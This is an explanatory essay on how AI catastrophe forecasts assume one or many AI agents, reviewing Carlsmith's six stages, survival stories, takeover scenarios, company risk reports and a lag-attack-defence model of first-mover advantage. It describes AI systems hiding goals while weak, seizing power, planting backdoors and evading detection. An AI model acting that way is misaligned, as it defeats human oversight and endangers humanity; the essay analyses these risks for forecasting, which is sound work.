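# How AI Risk Decompositions Assume a Number of AI Agents

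## What a risk decomposition is and how its wording can fix the number of agents

A risk decomposition is a forecast split into stages. Forecasters use decompositions to estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, usually defined as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The forecaster writes down a series of claims that together would amount to the catastrophe, gives each claim a probability assuming the earlier claims are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

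The result of a risk decomposition depends on its wording as well as its probabilities. "The AI" suggests a single powerful machine, while "AI systems" may cover thousands of machines that different companies built and run side by side. A forecaster who chooses one phrase over the other can therefore assume one AI or many without estimating how likely either is.

### The chain of conditional probabilities

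Take a small example with invented figures. Someone builds an AI system able to overpower humanity by 2050: 50 percent. That system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives its designers did not intend: 40 percent. It acts on those objectives and takes power: 50 percent. The product is 10 percent. In symbols, with S1, S2 and S3 for the stages and the upright bar read as "given":

P(S1 and S2 and S3) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2)

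Every figure after the first is conditional on the stages before it. The 40 percent is the chance of misalignment in worlds where someone has already built a system that strong. Those worlds may differ from the average one, perhaps because their engineers learned a lot about alignment along the way, or because they were in a hurry. The multiplication rule is exact however strongly the claims depend on each other, as long as the figures really are conditional in this way.

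In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the risk into six stages and multiplies their probabilities to get about 5 percent by 2070. He raised this estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He argues that a number conveys a best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and makes disagreement more productive. Because the forecast is split into stages, a reader who doubts only one of them can change that figure and see how the total changes. When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end figures, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

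He also listed the ways the method goes wrong. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have come true, so they treat the stages as less correlated than they are. They also avoid very high probabilities, so each extra stage tends to lower the overall probability. Using only one or two stages doesn't solve these problems, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen.

Another problem on Carlsmith's list bears directly on the number of agents. The catastrophe can happen even if one of the stages is false, but the product covers only worlds that satisfy every stage as worded. All other worlds count as safe, even if the people in them don't survive. Carlsmith therefore treated his figure as a lower bound and considered adding a percentage point or two. The right size for that correction depends on what the wording excludes. If a stage allows for only a single AI system,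 the product leaves out every catastrophe that many systems cause together.

### Singleton, unipolar, multipolar, decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom borrows "singleton", the set-theory term for a set with one member, to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine (roughly, one that far exceeds humans in ability), a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

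Bostrom adds that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. So millions of AI systems under one enforceable code would count as a singleton in his sense. The later essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, only for one ultimate AI that controls everything.

A world is unipolar when one AI system or other actor, called the singleton, holds decisive power. It is multipolar when several hold comparable power. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein distinguish the two by whether one superintelligence shapes the future or several do, by cooperating and fighting. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* applies the same terms to nations, which is legitimate but can be confusing. A world could be unipolar among states but multipolar among AI systems if one country dominated all the others while relying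 on thousands of AI agents from rival firms, none of them able to dominate the rest.

Decisive strategic advantage, as Carlsmith's later essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* uses the term, is the ability to disempower all of humanity if one tries. Bostrom's definition, as cited by a participant in Katja Grace's online reading group on his book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), requires advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for a single AI system but differ when there are several, because a group of systems could disempower humanity without any member dominating the others.

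It can also be unclear whose advantage it is. Joshua Fox, in the same reading group, offered the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men twice defeated millions. Another participant objected that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have such help too, and might end up in charge after a war between human factions, one of which it had been advising. Anyone who calls this a single agent's advantage is counting the allies among that agent's means, though someone else might count them as parties with power of their own.

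Carlsmith's essay sorts such cases by what the AI agents need from each other. An agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. A set of agents has a coordination advantage if its members are able to work together and would succeed by doing so. He adds cases in which many systems seize power without coordinating, over a short or a long period, leaving humans with no power. He calls these correlation advantages, but concedes that this stretches the term, since nobody needs to be following a strategy.

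### Five wordings that fix the number

The invented forecast above was implicitly about a single agent. Its first stage required a system that could overpower humanity by itself, and the words "that system" made the later stages about the same one. At least five kinds of wording have a similar effect.

The plainest way for wording to fix the number of agents is a singular noun, as in "The AI will hide its goals until it is strong enough to win." Taken literally, the sentence is about one machine, but it could also be a generic statement, like "the tiger is a solitary hunter", which is about tigers in general. The later stages usually show which the forecaster meant, because a generic AI cannot win a particular war. Writers slip into the singular without deciding to. Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, remarked that his earlier posts had basically discussed a single AI powerful enough to threaten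 humanity, and that there was no reason to look only at that case.

A definition can build in an assumption about the number of agents less visibly, by requiring one system to have every dangerous property: "A dangerous AI is a system that outperforms experts at hacking, makes long-range plans and understands how to gain power." This definition allows for many such systems, but it excludes a group whose members each have only one of the properties. Carlsmith's term "APS system" combines properties in the same way (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness). He acknowledges that this leaves something out. Part of the probability he gives to one of his stages being false comes from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, which together do not amount to an APS system, will do most of the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares require more of a single system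 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, AI counts as superintelligence once it "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", which puts nearly the whole range of human ability into one machine.

Other stages require one system to have a unilateral advantage, as in "By 2050 some AI system will be able to defeat all human defences without help." A forecaster can reasonably give such a stage a low probability even if the world is dangerous, as an argument in Carlsmith's essay shows. Suppose the only way to keep Agent A from being able to take over is to set Agents B, C and D to guard it. No agent can then win alone, so the stage's condition is not met, but the four might well be able to take over together if they could coordinate. Carlsmith notes that this does not follow automatically, since the guards may have no private channel through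 which to reach an agreement. Still, the answer at this stage can be "no" because of an arrangement that gives AI systems most of the power.

Some conditions pick out one system by the order in which it arrives, as in "If the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, humanity will lose control." This sentence allows for later superintelligences but gives them no role in the outcome. That is reasonable if the first one can stop the others from mattering. If it cannot, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a possibility the condition leaves out, which is that better systems, whose builders have learned from the failure, may soon replace a flawed first one. The word "first" also presupposes a fairly sharp line. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, so there may be a succession of systems with better and better odds, and no moment at which one acquires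 a decisive advantage.

Finally, a list of outcomes can leave out worlds with many AI systems, as this one does: "Either an aligned AI takes charge and humanity flourishes, or a misaligned AI takes charge and humanity is finished." *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* reads the scenario *AI 2027* in roughly this way. On that reading, the leading American company's AI either takes over the world or forms a coalition with its Chinese rival and splits the world with it, and there is no outcome with a lasting balance among many systems. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* does include such a balance, at least among nations, in its three main outcomes: unipolar, multipolar and existential catastrophe. But it lists catastrophe as an alternative to the multipolar outcome, so a catastrophe caused by many AI systems has to go under a heading that doesn't specify how many systems there are.

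In a chain, a world that fails a stage counts as safe. But if a list of outcomes that is supposed to be complete omits a world, that world's probability is divided among the listed outcomes, and the risk estimate may go up or down depending on which of them receive it.

### Three readings of "AI will be misaligned"

Plural or neutral wording does not remove the difficulty. For example, "AI will be misaligned", which could be a stage in many decompositions, can mean three things.

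- At least one: some AI system, somewhere, pursues objectives its designers did not intend, even if all the others behave well.
- Enough: misaligned systems hold enough power between them to change how things turn out for humanity.
- All: every AI system is misaligned, so that humans have no aligned system to turn to.

If the world contains one powerful AI system, these three readings make the same claim, which is probably why the sentence seems precise to someone picturing one system. With many systems, the readings can differ enormously. Sotala points out that the more AI projects there are, the more likely it is that containment fails in at least one of them. This is a good reason to believe the at-least-one reading, but it gives little reason to believe the other two. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that the harm from a rogue system can be limited where defence is as easy as attack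 and most systems are aligned, because the aligned ones can contain it and shut it down, much as societies live with a certain number of criminals. Carlsmith describes a multipolar disaster near the other extreme, in which basically all of the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and also drive most of the world's economic and technological growth.

The "enough" reading is the one that matters for catastrophe, but it is also the hardest to pin down, because the number of systems needed depends on the circumstances. If attack is far easier than defence, one misaligned system may be enough. If humans can correct any failure short of a general revolt, nearly every system would have to fail at about the same time. A forecaster who has not chosen a reading can also switch between them partway through the decomposition, by giving the misalignment stage a high probability because some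 system is bound to go wrong, and then estimating the next stage as though most systems had.

### When a hidden assumption matters

None of this shows that any particular forecast is wrong. An unstated assumption may be true. If the first system past a certain level can disable its rivals, "the AI" accurately describes the threat. The assumption may also be false but harmless. Carlsmith argues that the key risk is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He observes that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules the world. But a hidden assumption is still a practical problem, because the decomposition gives it no probability of its own and a reader who rejects it cannot tell which figure to change.

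There are four main views on whether the number of agents matters. The first is that a single system will decide the outcome, so a forecast about that system omits nothing important. The second is that only the combined power of AI systems relative to humans matters, however the systems divide it among themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour the third, which is that many agents lower the risk because some of them may be aligned and humans may keep some influence as members of a coalition. The fourth is that many agents add routes to catastrophe, because competition puts the cautious at a disadvantage and conflicts between agents can harm humans.

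## How published decompositions are worded

Carlsmith's decomposition mostly does not assume a single AI system. Its wording allows for any number of systems at the stages where the number matters most, though it excludes some many-agent catastrophes for other reasons. Carlsmith explains what his stages mean in more detail than anyone else discussed here, which makes his decomposition a good place to check whether forecasters habitually assume a single system.

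### Carlsmith's six stages

Carlsmith asks what will happen by 2070. Below are his stages, with the probabilities he gave them in 2021.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65 percent.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40 percent.
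4. Some deployed APS systems receive inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 percent.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The running product after each stage is 65, 52, 21, 14, 5.4 and 5.1 percent. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent in 2022 but did not change the 2021 figures for the separate stages.

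Stages 1 to 3 don't depend on how many systems exist. Stages 1 and 2 concern whether people can build a certain kind of machine and whether they will want to. Stage 3 compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one. The 40 percent is the chance that the safe one is much harder to build, not the share of systems that will turn out misaligned or the chance that any particular one will. If it is much harder, every developer faces the same problem, which Carlsmith mentions as one way the safety of different systems can be correlated even if their developers never coordinate.

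A singleton assumption would cause the most error at stage 4, but the phrases "some deployed APS systems" and "collectively" both avoid it. One system could cause the trillion dollars of damage, or a thousand systems could cause slightly more than a billion each. Of the three readings of "AI will be misaligned", stage 4 is closest to "at least one". The required damage moves it towards "enough", since one misbehaving system that steals a little money wouldn't reach the threshold.

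Stage 5 uses the "enough" reading outright. The power that AI systems gain "in aggregate" must be enough to disempower humanity, whether one system holds it or thousands do.

Carlsmith also explicitly rejects the singleton assumption. He disagrees with people he has talked to who think the risk depends on AI progress being very fast, discontinuous with past trends, concentrated in one actor's hands, driven by AI systems improving AI, or driven by one system improving itself. He says he will assume none of these.

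If anything, his estimates lean the other way. His reasons for the 65 percent at stage 4 are largely about the number of developers. He expects them to vary widely in caution, is pessimistic about international coordination, and thinks the less responsible ones will use APS systems despite the risk, which will pressure the others to do the same. Stage 4 as worded doesn't mention developers, but the estimate assumes there are several, so a reader who expects one cautious developer to control every APS system should probably lower it.

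### What Carlsmith's wording still excludes

The obvious restriction is the definition of an APS system, which requires one system to have advanced capabilities, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what it would gain from power. However, Carlsmith lets an advanced system consist of many smaller ones, and lets a planner consist of parts that do not themselves plan. His example is a company that automates its chief executive. One model predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that should score well, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks for further systems. The assembly counts as an APS system because it pursues higher earnings within the law, even though no single component does.

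Someone designed that assembly, whereas the definition is harder to apply to components that different firms own and nobody meant to fit together. Carlsmith accepts that modular systems might come to behave like an agent by accident, and presumably such systems would count too. A population of specialised systems that never act together as a planner would not count, even if their combined effects were large.

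Worlds like that fail stage 2, so they are part of the 20 percent probability that Carlsmith gives to stage 2 being false. Stage 1 has a probability of 65 percent, so the worlds that fail at stage 2 hold 13 percent of the total probability, and the calculation counts all of them as safe. If one in ten of them ended in catastrophe anyway (an invented figure), the estimated risk would rise by 1.3 percentage points, about the size of Carlsmith's allowance for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his stages.

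The requirement that systems seek power also excludes cases that his allowance doesn't cover. He sets aside cases in which AI gives power to the wrong humans, and cases in which misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. He argues that a misaligned system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has and won't resist when people step in, so people should be able to notice the problem and contain it. This is persuasive for one system but less so for an economy that runs on many, where people might be unable to switch any of them off because they depend on them. The requirement therefore excludes a class of catastrophe that is much easier to imagine with many systems than with one, although it doesn't assume a single system, since many systems can seek power too.

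Carlsmith also assesses alignment one system at a time. Andrew Critch and David Krueger had proposed sorting alignment problems by the numbers of human stakeholders and AI systems. Carlsmith considers only the cases with one AI system, whether it answers to one designer or several. Critch thinks the focus should be on the case with many people and many systems. Carlsmith disagrees, and says he would feel substantially better about the situation if developers could align one system with one person.

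Under Carlsmith's own definitions, though, other AI systems still matter. Stage 3 concerns what he calls practical alignment, which means that a system avoids misaligned power-seeking on the inputs it will in fact receive, and other AI systems help determine those inputs. He describes a system that behaves well long after deployment because a bid for power isn't worth the risk of getting caught, but stops once other misaligned systems have disrupted civilisation enough to change that calculation. Whether a trained system is practically aligned could therefore depend on how many other AI systems there are.

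In his appendix, Carlsmith rewrites the forecast in positive terms, as a series of ways for things to turn out fine. Stage 4 becomes the claim, which he puts at 35 percent, that APS systems won't receive inputs on which they seek power in high-impact ways. This version drops the word "some". Read as the strict negation of the original, it means that no set of deployed systems does a trillion dollars of damage, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about how APS systems generally behave, which is a much easier condition to meet. Carlsmith's totals agree across the versions, but he says he tried to make them agree, so they don't show that other people would read the two wordings the same way. Any forecast of survival has to deal with this ambiguity, because denying that some system fails means claiming that none does.

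### Survival stories and how many systems must be safe

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) forecast whether humanity will survive. They begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen.

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so extremely powerful AI never arrives.
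- Cultural plateau: people everywhere outlaw the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful systems with dangerous goals exist, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these stories is enough to prevent destruction, so destruction requires all four to fail, and its probability is the product of their four chances of failure. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this probability for several imaginary forecasters rather than settling on one estimate. For each forecaster, they give every story a chance of success, assuming the stories before it have failed.

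| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance, and report a risk of roughly 24 to 81 percent. The lower end should be about 32 percent, because 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316. The error doesn't affect their main conclusion that the risk is significant, at least 5 percent or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent would still need to give alignment and oversight a combined 75 percent to lower the risk to 5 percent.

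These figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years, while his stop at 2070. Humanity also counts as surviving in them if AI systems take political control but leave people considerable autonomy in their private lives, an outcome Carlsmith would probably call disempowerment.

Carlsmith's total is too low if his stages miss a route to catastrophe, while the total from the four survival stories is too high if they miss a way to survive, because that outcome is counted as destruction. Cappelen and colleagues note that one could add a layer for other survival stories, but they leave this to the reader.

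In the paper, "extremely powerful" describes AI systems collectively. The paper argues that the danger doesn't require superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with human-level ability could end up running much of the economy and many weapons systems. It calls this "supernumerosity". This makes a technical plateau harder to achieve than it sounds, since a barrier that stops anyone from building a machine smarter than people wouldn't stop anyone from running a million copies of one that is about as smart. A cultural plateau needs nearly universal compliance because if one developer stops, its rivals carry on.

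Cappelen and colleagues define alignment as AI systems having goals that prevent them from destroying humanity, without specifying whether one system, most of them or all of them must have such goals. Their supporting argument suggests that all must. They imagine AI systems that have no interest in humans and leave the Earth without harming anyone. AI companies would then build more, because they want systems they can use. A harmless system does nothing to make its successor harmless, so survival by alignment seems to require that every extremely powerful system be safe, including later ones. Aligned systems might instead protect people from misaligned ones, but that wouldn't be survival by alignment as defined, because the misaligned systems' own goals wouldn't be stopping them.

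The figure for oversight depends on what "alignment" means, because that figure assumes that alignment has failed. If alignment means that all systems are safe, it fails as soon as one is unsafe, and oversight may have to deal with only a few unsafe systems. But Cappelen and colleagues introduce oversight as a rescue for a world in which powerful systems emerge and "those powerful systems are misaligned", which seems to mean all of them.

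An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose both plateaus have failed, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that all systems are aligned, a 40 percent chance that most but not all are, and a 40 percent chance that most are misaligned. The forecaster also thinks oversight would work 80 percent of the time against a misaligned minority and 20 percent of the time against a misaligned majority. If alignment succeeds only when all systems are aligned, it fails with probability 80 percent. The minority and majority cases are equally likely, so oversight fails in half of these failures overall, and the risk is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. If the forecaster holds the same beliefs but pictures only the misaligned majority when judging oversight, the risk comes out at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent.

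Oversight has to work on every dangerous system. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, partly because different systems in different places under different safety methods would create many chances for failure. Unless these risks are perfectly correlated, they add up. For illustration, an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 each year comes to about 26 percent over 3,000 years, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 comes to about 95 percent. Much of this is due to the long time frame, and the argument would be a good deal weaker for a forecast that ended in 2070.

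"AI Survival Stories" describes one survival story that depends on there being many agents, in which misaligned AI systems fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in stable conflict with one another. The paper classifies this story as a limiting case of oversight, which is an awkward fit because nobody in it detects or disables anything. A forecaster who judges oversight by the quality of shutdown switches and lie detectors for AI will probably give no weight to a stalemate between AI systems.

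### Models that make the number explicit

*AI risk model*, Sotala's flowchart without probabilities, instead treats the number of AI systems as something to forecast. It distinguishes a single AI, several AIs with shared goals, and several with differing goals. A single AI or a small number is likely if the crucial breakthrough is hard to guess, if AI needs so much hardware that few can afford it, or if regulation restricts development to a few authorised groups. A long take-off with open competition leads to a large number. A very short take-off can leave one AI dominant even when many teams are close behind.

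The number of AIs then affects the outcome. With few AIs, developers may have time to align them, or may accept weaker performance in exchange for safety. With many, the aligned AIs may lose out to competitors whose developers skipped that work. Sotala's "few" and "many" therefore describe competitive pressure among developers more than the number of AIs. One careful company running a million AIs would have the time that Sotala associates with having few, while three reckless companies with one AI each would not.

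Sotala is also unsure that the count is always meaningful. If several AIs share information so fully that they can all process the same data at once, he doesn't see what separates them from one AI with many subunits, and suspects the difference is a matter of degree. The distinction makes more sense when each AI has developed its own concepts and must translate what it learns from the others. A commenter on the post added that two AIs could be very different from one, as two nuclear superpowers were very different from one, so "a single or a small number" may group cases that should be separate.

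Accounts of how an AI takeover might happen are often clearer about the number of AI agents than chains of probabilities are. Seven well-known scenarios differ in speed, in whether one system or many take over, and in whether the misalignment is outer (developers trained the system towards the wrong objective) or inner (the system acquired a different objective from the one it was trained on).

- Brain in a box: one system suddenly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over. Fast, one system, outer or inner misalignment.
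- Flash economy, by Andrew Critch: several systems become superintelligent within months, divide up the Earth, and maximise production until people can no longer survive. Fast, many systems, outer misalignment.
- *What failure looks like*, part 1, by Paul Christiano: systems across society pursue targets such as fewer reported crimes, and people gradually lose control. Slow, many systems, outer misalignment.
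- *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, also by Christiano: systems trained to make the world look good to human judges end up controlling what the judges see. Slow, many systems, outer misalignment.
- Production Web, by Critch: automated industries maximise output and use up resources that people need to live. Slow, many systems, outer misalignment.
- *What failure looks like*, part 2: systems pick up unrelated goals in training, behave obediently while they are weak, and take control during a crisis. Slow, many systems, inner misalignment.
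- *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by Daniel Kokotajlo: many systems spread through the economy, and then one pulls ahead and defeats the rest. Slow, one system, outer or inner misalignment.

Five of the seven end with many systems in charge, which is evidence against the idea that people who worry about AI takeover can only picture one machine. The number can also change within a scenario. Kokotajlo's is multipolar for most of the story and unipolar at the end, so a forecaster who used "the AI" at every stage would be accurate only about the ending.

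Carlsmith's stages fit the slow scenarios with many systems better than they fit brain in a box. Stage 4 is about deployed systems, and much of his reasoning there concerns decisions to deploy and the smaller failures that might warn people in time. A sudden takeover would allow few such decisions or warnings. The stages don't fit the slow scenarios perfectly, though. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, official measures keep improving while people lose control, so a forecaster waiting for a trillion dollars of visible damage might not notice that stage 4 had come true.

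Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, goes further and assumes many actors. His first assumption, "A Multipolar, Human-Driven World", is that no single actor decisively dominates the coming decades and that power stays with a variety of people and institutions. He means to exclude only the extreme case in which one actor could ignore the united opposition of everyone else. By this standard, the world was multipolar even when the United States was at its strongest after the Cold War. He also assumes that change is slow enough for people to keep up with and that no AI agent is insatiable in the way a machine bent on making endless paperclips would be.

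Given these assumptions, Bales makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment; these harms will interact and be much worse together than separately; and the result could be an existential catastrophe. He argues that each claim is plausible enough to take seriously but doesn't give a probability for any of them. Because he states his assumptions, a reader who wants a number can estimate the probability of catastrophe if they hold, multiply it by the probability that they do, and estimate the risk in other cases separately.

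Bales's assumption of a multipolar world, however, concerns the balance of power among governments and companies, not among AI agents. He expects AI agents to proliferate but leaves their number loosely specified. He does notice a similar problem in counting harms. Someone could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms, which would increase the number of harms without changing anything else. He therefore asks for a division that is natural and useful, and counting AI agents may require the same kind of judgement.

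### One model, its copies, or every developer's models

The decomposition in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has only two steps, that someone builds superintelligence and that everyone then dies. "Anyone" means that one developer is enough, so the care taken by ten companies doesn't help if an eleventh goes ahead. "It" means that one superintelligence is enough. Taken literally, the title doesn't predict that there will be only one, and it would still be true if several appeared together. It does exclude a world in which somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence and other AI systems contain it. The book therefore needs an argument that this can't happen. A reader who thinks it can happen disagrees that building one is sufficient for everyone to die, however likely they think it is that someone will build one.

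Companies' own risk assessments use a different unit, the company's own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a section on sabotage by AI that includes the heading "Relevant AI model(s)". The bracketed plural leaves open how many of the company's models are meant. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the same report's argument about AI automating research and development, and described the source of the risk as Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model. A model is a trained set of parameters that the company runs as a great many copies at once, so the singular noun "model" can refer to a large population of agents.

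In a second report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for a security audience. Anthropic assesses the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations by the models the report covers. Counting computations is close to number-neutral, because the count is the same whether someone regards a thousand copies as one agent or as a thousand.

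The number of copies also matters in Anthropic's argument that it would catch a misbehaving model. A model that tries to cause harm will probably try more than once, many of the attempts will happen where the company is monitoring, and detecting one should be enough to trigger a response. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of twenty independent attempts would be 88 percent (again, invented figures). By this argument, having many copies helps the defenders, but the argument depends heavily on the attempts being independent, since a blind spot that hides one copy's behaviour may hide every copy's.

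In this assessment, Anthropic considers whether its models might sabotage research at rival companies, or help later models by planting backdoors in code or tampering with training data. It does not try to estimate the danger from rivals' models that go wrong on their own. That limit is reasonable for a company's report on its own products, but "low" ratings from several developers would not establish a low rating for the industry.

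METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a wider unit. It assesses the misalignment risk from AI agents in use inside frontier developers, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The wording covers multiple agents and multiple companies, but it doesn't settle whether the worry is that agents at one company go rogue or that agents at several do so together, which are very different events.

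### The wordings compared

The last column of the table records whether the authors say how many AI systems they have in mind.

| Decomposition | Key wording | Implied number | Stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | "some deployed APS systems"; "collectively"; "in aggregate" | Any number, if APS systems seek power | Yes, one or many |
| Cappelen and colleagues | "AI systems"; "their goals" | Many, all of which must be safe or under control | Partly: they discuss many systems but don't say how many must be aligned |
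| *AI risk model* | A single AI or a small number; a large number | Left open as a question | Yes |
| Seven takeover scenarios | One system or many, as a label for each scenario | One in two scenarios, many in five | Yes |
| Bales | "A Multipolar, Human-Driven World" | Many human actors; AI agents also numerous | Yes for human actors, loosely for AI agents |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | "Anyone"; "It" | One is enough | Partly, through the title's condition |
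| Anthropic, 2026 reports | "Relevant AI model(s)"; models covered | Many copies of a few models from one developer | Yes for the models, less so for the copies |
| METR, four-company assessment | AI agents inside frontier developers | Many agents at several companies | Yes, but not whether they act together |

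## The view that one system will decide the outcome

"The AI" is the right phrase for a forecast if the first system to take a large lead can prevent all later ones from gaining enough power to change the outcome. Whether those later systems are aligned would then make no difference.

Bostrom's singleton can by definition prevent threats to its own supremacy. His book *Superintelligence* describes how an AI project might get into that position, in an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote. The project's AI takes nine months to go from human level to a crossover point, after which most of its improvement comes from its own work, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A second project that starts six months later reaches the crossover point in month 15, when the first has had a strong superintelligence for three months. Bostrom concludes that the first project would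 have a decisive strategic advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an even more lopsided contest. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose paper *The Problem* compares a superintelligence at its weakest to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do. Such a nation would do about two hundred years of thinking a week, so a one-month lead would give it more than eight hundred years of thinking. MIRI accepts that slow experiments would hold back the resulting technology. It also argues that a superintelligence would have a motive to attack rivals, because humans could build a second one with different goals. A superintelligence with "an easy way to eliminate all rivals" would therefore probably take it.

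However, the advantage MIRI predicts is "over humans". Two superintelligences that appeared in the same month could both have that advantage without either being able to defeat the other. The singular wording is justified only if the first can also stop the second.

Paul Christiano doubted that one system would decide the outcome without very rapid change. In Katja Grace's reading group, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought that other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give a decisive advantage, especially if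 it surprised most of the world.

A lead also decides the outcome only if the leader uses it. Joshua Fox suggested in the same discussion that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. Another participant doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. In any case, the United States didn't try, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI system that obeys a cautious developer might also hold back. Singular wording could then be accurate for a misaligned first system but not for an aligned one, because an aligned system that leaves its rivals alone would allow a misaligned system to emerge later.

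### A model with four times

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the first-mover argument into what they call the lag-attack-defence model. In it, two AI systems both plan strategically and seek power. The first tries to disable the second, which tries to protect itself. The model represents this contest with four lengths of time.

- Takeoff time runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
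- Lag time runs from the start of the first system's takeoff to the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers the other system unless that system has already completed its defence. Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the first system can attack after takeoff time plus attack time. The second is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

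takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence

Suppose the defender is 30 days behind the attacker, an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 10. If takeoff takes 5 days, the attack comes on day 25, and the defence would have been ready on day 45. If takeoff takes 500 days, the attack comes on day 520 and the defence would have been ready on day 540, so the attacker still wins by 20 days.

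This result is odd given the usual arguments about whether AI progress will be fast or slow, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that both takeoffs take the same amount of time. If the second team copies the first team's methods and finishes its takeoff ten days faster, the attacker's margin shrinks by ten days. The second is that an attack always succeeds against an undefended system and never succeeds against a defended one, however strong the attacker is. In Bostrom's example, by contrast, the front-runner wins because its capabilities have grown far beyond its rival's. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff does matter if relative capability affects the odds of success.

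### A lag of months and a lag of days

Nobody knows the four times, but a forecaster can assign probabilities to the order of three of them: the lag, the attack time and the defence time. The first system is certain to win if defence takes longer than attack, even with no lag. It is also certain to win if the lag is longer than the attack time, because the attack then lands before the second system has finished takeoff. If the attack time is the longest of the three, the order doesn't settle the outcome.

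Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through an example in which someone expects a lag of months and expects attack and defence each to take days, with defence about twice as quick. The table gives their probabilities, then an invented set for a lag of days. Both sets give a 0.22 chance that defence takes longer than attack, so the sets differ only in beliefs about the lag.

| Order, longest first | First system certain to win? | Lag of months | Lag of days |
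|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, lag, defence | No | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Attack, defence, lag | No | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Lag, attack, defence | Yes | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Yes | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Yes | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Yes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Minimum chance of a unipolar outcome | | 0.92 | 0.32 |

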